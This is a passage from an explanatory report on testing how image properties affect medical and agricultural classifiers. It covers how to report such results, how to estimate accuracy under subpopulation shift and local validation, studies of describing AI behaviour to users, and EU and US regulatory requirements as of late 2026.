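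Two readers checked 240 edits that each added or removed one of six findings, without knowing which method had produced each image. They accepted an edit only if it made the requested change, left other findings alone and had no serious visual faults. They accepted 93.3% of the edits, compared with 91.7% for a simpler version of the editor that used a mask only for this final blending. Afaq and Raza did not test how the edits affected a diagnostic classifier. Such a test would need to account for invalid edits, since the readers rejected 6.7% of those they checked.

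## Reporting the results and judging whether a model fits the data

The person who decides whether to use a classifier is often not the one who tested it. A doctor may get the results from the vendor or a research group and have to judge from a few pages whether the model will work on patients the testers never saw. The sentence "asymmetry significantly influences the output (p < 0.01)" is little help, because the doctor can't tell from it how large the influence is, which patients it concerns or how the testers measured asymmetry.

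### What to report for each property

The table shows an invented entry for one property, with the details that a doctor would need.

| Item | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Property | Mouth asymmetry: the difference in height between the two corners of the mouth |
| Range | 0 to 14 mm; half of the patients are below 4 mm |
| Measurement error | Two people measuring the same photograph differed by 1 mm on average |
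| Data | One smiling and one sad photograph of each of 100 adults, from one hospital and one camera |
| Method | Software lowered one corner of the mouth by 5 mm |
| Effect on smiling faces | The happy score fell by 0.08 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.11) |
| Effect on sad faces | No change detected in the sad score (95% interval −0.03 to 0.03); the test had an 80% chance of detecting a change of 0.04 |
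| Flips, smiling faces | 9 of 100 labels changed from right to wrong and 1 from wrong to right |
| Checks on the edits | Two people inspected every picture and had 12 redone; a sham edit lowered the happy score by 0.01 |
| Not tested | Children, other cameras, other expressions, involuntary movements |

The entry gives the effect per 5 mm because a doctor can picture 5 mm. An effect "per editing step" would mean nothing to someone who hasn't seen the edited photographs.

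For smiling faces, the estimate of 0.08 is below the clinic's rejection threshold of 0.1, but the interval extends above it, so 100 patients are too few to tell whether the true value is below the threshold. The clinic should also compare its own patients with those in the test, because someone whose smile differs by 12 mm between the two sides may lose much more than 0.08.

For sad faces, the interval shows that an effect larger than 0.03 in either direction is unlikely. The clinic could not learn this from "not significant" alone.

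Testers should list the properties they left out, because readers may assume that a property missing from the report is harmless. They should also give the total number of tests they ran, so that readers can estimate how many false alarms to expect. Finally, they should state the exact version of the classifier, because further training can change a property's influence.

### Tick tables, distributions and curves

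A tick table is the most compact display. It marks each combination of property and output that has a significant result. Büchner and colleagues use one for their 12 properties and seven emotions. The table is a good guide to what to examine next, but it doesn't show the size or direction of an influence.

For properties with two values, they also draw violin plots, whose outlines are wider at scores that more images have. These plots make it easy to see that the patients' happy scores cluster at both extremes.

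Results for a continuous property need to be plotted as a curve. *Analyzing the Behavior of Cauliflower Harvest-Readiness Models by Investigating Feature Relevances* (Penzel, Kierdorf and colleagues, 2023) presents such curves for networks that predict from drone photographs whether a cauliflower will be ready for harvest within three days. The base model was right 72.41% of the time. An adjusted version reached 88.14% by grouping the base model's heat maps into clusters, using the clusters to judge which predictions were unreliable, and reversing those predictions. A third network, trained only on everyday photographs, served as a comparison.

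The researchers tested eight properties on 194 images with the same committee of three tests that Büchner and colleagues used, holding the true class fixed:

| Property | Base model | Adjusted model | Everyday photographs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording date | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Average brightness | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ |
| Diameter of the head | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ |
| Diameter of the whole plant | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Amount of weeds | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
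| Plot, row and column in the field (three properties) | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |

The curves show the average and spread of the harvest score as the property varies, separately for plants that were ready and plants that were not. Each point summarizes the scores inside a window that moves along the property's values. For the recording date, which took only four values, there is one point per date.

The brightness curves are the most useful result for a farmer. Among plants that were not ready, both models gave clearly higher scores once average brightness exceeded about 70, on images that ranged from roughly 50 to 100. Among ready plants, the scores rose only slightly. The models may therefore classify plants as ready too early in photographs taken in bright sunshine. Both models had a tick for brightness, but the adjusted model's curve was flatter.

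The curves also make the cross for recording date less reassuring, because the adjusted model's scores still rose with later dates, though less steeply and not significantly. With 194 images and a significance threshold of 0.01, even a straight-line test would miss a correlation of 0.19 about half the time. The cross for weeds is even less reassuring, because the researchers estimated the amount of weeds with software that sorted image patches by colour and sometimes misclassified them.

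Penzel and colleagues warn against reading such a curve as the effect of changing the property, because it compares different plants. Date and brightness are related, probably through the weather on each day, so each curve may partly reflect the other property. The head's diameter has a similar problem. Leaves cover the head in many photographs, and the researchers conclude that the network estimates its size from what is visible. The network could also be responding to other signs of maturity that accompany a large head.

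A curve can look smooth even where it is based on very little data. The plots contain no unready plants from the last recording date, 3 September, so nobody can tell how the models would score one. Printing the number of images below each part of a curve would show these gaps.

### From influence to suitability

To judge whether a classifier is suitable, an expert first has to decide whether the properties that influence it are relevant to the task. Farmers judge a cauliflower by the size of its head, so a harvest model should respond to head size but not to sunshine.

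Next comes how common the property is in the expert's own data. Suppose an emotion classifier is right for 90% of faces without electrodes and 60% of faces with them. If a share q of the photographs shows electrodes, its overall accuracy is

accuracy = (1 − q) × 90% + q × 60%

In a hospital where 2% of the photographs show electrodes, this gives

0.98 × 90% + 0.02 × 60% = 89.4%

In a research clinic where half of them do, it gives

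0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 60% = 75%

Both places use the same classifier, and its accuracy within each group is the same. Only the proportions of the groups differ, which is called subpopulation shift. If the clinic needs at least 85% accuracy, it can use this classifier as long as no more than one photograph in six shows electrodes.

A classifier with a good overall figure can still perform poorly on a minority of cases. In the hospital, 20 of every 1,000 photographs show electrodes, and the classifier gets eight of those 20 wrong. The hospital may decide to have a person assess these 20 and use the classifier for the rest.

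Whether an influence changes a decision depends on how people use the output. A surgeon might compare a patient's happy scores before and after an operation. If glasses lower both scores by 0.10, the difference between them is still correct. Asymmetry is a bigger problem because the operation changes it. Part of any rise in the score could come from the improved symmetry, even if the patient's smile looks no happier to other people.

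Some errors also do more harm than others. Suppose two skin cancer classifiers are each tested on 1,000 lesions, of which 50 are melanomas. The first misses 5 melanomas and raises 95 false alarms, while the second misses 25 and raises 75, so both are right 90% of the time. If the clinic considers one missed melanoma as bad as 20 false alarms, the first classifier's errors are as bad as 5 × 20 + 95 = 195 false alarms, and the second's are as bad as 25 × 20 + 75 = 575. An influence that causes missed cancers, as coloured patches did, can therefore matter more than a larger one that causes false alarms.

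### When accuracy within a group carries over

The calculation for electrodes assumes that the classifier will be as accurate for each group in the new place as it was in the old one, but not that electrodes cause the errors. If faces with electrodes also tend to be badly lit, and the lighting causes the errors, the prediction of 75% will still be right in any clinic with equally bad lighting, but not in one with better lighting. The cause therefore matters when conditions differ between the two places, or when the clinic hopes to improve accuracy by removing the electrodes.

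A group can also contain different kinds of cases. Suppose the classifier is right for 80% of patients with mild palsy and 40% of patients with severe palsy. If the test group contained equal numbers of both, its accuracy for palsy was 60%. A specialist clinic where 90% of palsy patients have severe palsy should expect

0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 40% = 44%

The mix of classes has the same effect. ResidualMaskNet recognised 98% of surprised faces with electrodes but none of the disgusted ones, so its overall accuracy on faces with electrodes could be anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on which expressions people make.

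The probability that a positive result is correct also depends on the mix of classes. In the test by Winkler and colleagues, 23 of the 130 lesions were melanomas. Without ink, the classifier labelled 39 lesions as melanoma, and 22 of those labels (56%) were correct. In a screening programme where 1% of lesions are melanomas, the same sensitivity and specificity would give about 96 correct melanoma labels and 1,574 false ones per 10,000 lesions, so only about 6% of the melanoma labels would be correct.

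One remedy is to divide the groups further, for example by severity and expression. But each division leaves fewer cases per group, so the estimates become less certain. Dividing the old data also cannot correct for something new, such as a camera the testers never used.

### Checking the model on local patients

The most direct solution is to run the classifier on some of the clinic's own photographs and have people label them. Even a small sample can reveal a serious failure. If the classifier is right for 40 of 50 patients, the 95% interval for its accuracy runs from 67% to 89%. If it is right for 160 of 200, the interval narrows to between 74% and 85%. These intervals assume one photograph per patient.

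A random sample is inefficient when the property is rare. If 2% of the photographs show electrodes, a sample of 200 will contain only about four. The clinic could instead pick 100 photographs with electrodes and 100 without, estimate the classifier's accuracy on each group, and combine the two estimates using the formula above. If the classifier is right for 60 of the 100 faces with electrodes, the interval for that group runs from 50% to 69%. Averaging the results over all 200 photographs would give the wrong overall accuracy, because half of them show electrodes and only 2% of the clinic's photographs do.

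The people who label the sample should not see the classifier's answers, which could influence theirs. For patients with facial palsy, they also need to agree on what counts as the correct label. The clinic should ask the patients themselves if it wants to know what they mean to express, or other people if it wants to know how others see them.

If the clinic uses the sample to adjust the classifier's threshold, it needs a second sample to measure the classifier's accuracy. The adjusted threshold will fit chance features of the first sample, so measuring accuracy on that sample would make the classifier look more accurate than it is.

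### Estimating accuracy without labels

Labelling takes time, so researchers have developed ways to estimate a classifier's accuracy on new images without labelling them. One is average thresholded confidence, introduced in 2022. Suppose the classifier was right for 90% of the vendor's labelled photographs. The vendor finds the level that the classifier's confidence exceeds on 90% of those photographs, say 0.62. The clinic then runs the classifier on its own unlabelled photographs. If its confidence exceeds 0.62 on 70% of them, the estimated accuracy is 70%.

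Estimating accuracy from a classifier's confidence on unlabelled images works if the classifier becomes less confident when it makes more mistakes. If it labels a palsy patient's smile "sad" with a confidence of 0.95, the method will count that label as correct. No method can rule out such errors from unlabelled images alone, because the same photographs and scores could occur with different true labels.

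Another approach is to train a second classifier to tell the vendor's photographs from the clinic's. If it succeeds easily, the two collections differ, and the photographs it rates as most typical of the clinic are good ones to inspect. But the difference may be harmless, such as the colour of the wall behind the patients. Both approaches are better for deciding which photographs to label first than for replacing the labels.

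### Do descriptions of a model's behaviour improve decisions?

This reporting is only worthwhile if it helps people make better decisions. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tested this with 225 crowd workers. Each person either told real hotel reviews from fake ones, classified satellite images or identified birds. For each task, 25 people worked alone, 25 saw an AI's answers, and 25 saw both the AI's answers and short descriptions of where it was weak, such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance".

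The researchers made up the AI's answers to control its accuracy. Of the 30 items each person labelled, the AI was right on 19 of the 20 ordinary ones, 2 of the 5 in one weak group and 1 of the 5 in the other. In the bird task, the weak groups were two kinds of wren and two kinds of woodpecker.

In two of the three tasks, people who had the AI's answers and the descriptions were more accurate than people working alone. The 95% interval for the improvement was 6 to 22 percentage points for the reviews and 0 to 16 for the birds. The difference was not significant for the satellite images, where people working alone were already right about 90% of the time.

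Overall accuracy did not differ significantly in any task between people who saw the descriptions and people who saw only the AI's answers, which is the comparison that isolates the effect of the descriptions. The best evidence in favour of the descriptions comes from the woodpeckers. People who saw only the AI's answers did worse on these birds than people working alone, while people who also saw the descriptions did not. The descriptions probably stopped them from accepting the AI's wrong answers.

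The descriptions did not help participants with the groups of reviews where the AI performed poorly. Because every review was either real or fake, participants could have reversed the AI's answer whenever its stated accuracy was below 50%, which would have made them right on 26 of the 30 reviews (87%). Always accepting the AI's answer would have made them right on 22 (73%), and the average participant did worse than that in every condition. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that participants did not know whether to override the AI when it was probably wrong. A clinic that tells its doctors that accuracy is 60% for patients with electrodes should therefore also tell them what to do, for example to ignore the label and assess the photograph themselves.

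Among people who saw the descriptions, accuracy in the reviews task rose by about 0.6 percentage points with each item, so practice may help too. The descriptions had no significant effect on how much people trusted the AI or how helpful they found it, so user ratings of a report are a poor substitute for measuring users' decisions.

Burkart, Robert and Huber's *Are you sure?* (2020) had a more negative result, finding that people did not make more use of an interpretable model's advice. Eighty crowd workers predicted students' grades on a scale from 0 to 20, received a model's advice and could then revise their prediction. One group got advice from a simple, interpretable model, with an explanation of which characteristics it used. The other three groups got advice from a more complex model, with either no explanation, an explanation of that one prediction or an overview of the model's behaviour.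 Advice improved predictions in every group. The study does not isolate the effect of interpretability, because the simple model was also less accurate. Its average error was 4.64 points, compared with 2.90 for the complex one, and the researchers told participants these figures.

Explanations can even do harm. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (Hong, Hullman and Bertini, 2020) reviews earlier studies in which users of clinical software relied too heavily on its recommendations, and data scientists misused interpretability tools and trusted the results too much. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) reports that findings on showing a model's confidence are also mixed.

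The format of a report can affect how quickly and how well people use it. In *Impact Assessment Card* (2025), 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public did tasks using either a full report on the risks and benefits of an AI system or a short card. All three groups worked faster and better with the card. Compliance experts, for example, took an average of 7 minutes 24 seconds with the card and 9 minutes 55 seconds with the report. Some participants found the card too simple for complex decisions, so it may be best to start with a one-page summary and follow it with the full results.

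Testers are also poor judges of what doctors find clear. In *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (2025), clinicians in an expert group discussed models that predict the risk of a heart attack. They found LIME's charts hard to interpret, although the data scientists considered them simple. The clinicians cared more about a model's overall performance and regulatory approval than its technical details. None of these studies gave doctors property test results and measured their decisions about patients, so it is still unknown whether such results would help.

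### Model cards and clinical labels

A model card is a short document describing a model's purpose, training data, performance and limitations. It is the natural place to report the results of property tests, but many cards lack far more basic information. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) examined the cards of 500 published models by hand. About 74% had no information about the model's evaluation, and 91% lacked complete information about its uses. Models with fuller cards performed only slightly better.

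*Transparency-First Medical Language Models* (2026) proposes a more detailed version of these cards for models that process medical text. The card names the user, the decision that the model may inform, the uses to avoid and the person who must check the output. It also includes results for subgroups with their statistical uncertainty, robustness tests and known types of error. A table of property effects would fit under the subgroup results or the robustness tests.

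### What European law requires

As adopted in 2024, Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk to supply instructions for use. These must state the system's intended purpose, its accuracy and the known circumstances that could make it dangerous. Where appropriate, they must also give its performance for specific groups of people. This comes close to reporting accuracy by property, but it doesn't require anyone to test whether the property causes the differences in accuracy. The Act applies to any company that sells AI systems in the EU, wherever it is based, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

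These requirements do not apply yet. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them:

| High-risk systems | Requirements apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, including emotion recognition | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by Annex I, including medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its researchers keep up to date, only the quality management standard for high-risk systems had appeared by October 2026, and the rest were still in development.

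Medical device makers had hoped for an exemption. Their trade association, MedTech Europe, complains in its statement *AI Act deal lands* (2026) that medical devices, unlike industrial AI, did not get one. A separate proposal that is not yet law could still change this. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of Annex I with lighter obligations under the AI Act, according to LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025).

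A system already on the market when the requirements start to apply must meet them only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A clinic that buys a classifier in 2026 may therefore never receive the instructions that Article 13 describes. Under the Omnibus, organisations that use high-risk systems may also process sensitive personal data to detect bias, where this is strictly necessary and under strict safeguards. Previously, the AI Act allowed only providers to do this. The change could help a hospital test whether a patient's ethnicity influences a classifier.

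The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists emotion recognition in workplaces and educational institutions among the prohibited practices, so an employer could not simply use the clinic's classifier to monitor its staff.

### What American rules require

In the United States, the closest equivalent has been a rule for electronic health record software. Since January 2025, federally certified record software that offers a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, has had to show users 31 "source attributes". Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) explains that these include the tool's developer, funding, intended patients, known risks, training data, validation process and performance. The rule has covered only tools that came with certified record software, not all medical classifiers.

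The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the agency responsible, has now decided to abolish this requirement. It first proposed to remove 34 of the 60 certification criteria and to drop the "model card" from another. According to the law firm Reed Smith, it cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility. Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* that the final rule of October 2026 removes only 14 criteria. The rule still eliminates the model card, according to Pennic (2026) in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*.

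ONC is right that the benefit is unproven, since even the studies of short, specific descriptions had mixed results. But those studies tested different formats on different people, so they are not evidence that the 31 attributes were useless to hospitals.

The change had not taken effect by early December 2026. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the final rule, sets the effective date at 60 days after publication (27 December), and some parts take effect on 1 January 2027. It amends only the rules for health information technology, not the Food and Drug Administration's separate labelling rules for medical devices. After that date, hospitals can still make the 31 attributes a condition of purchase and ask for property test results in the same contract.
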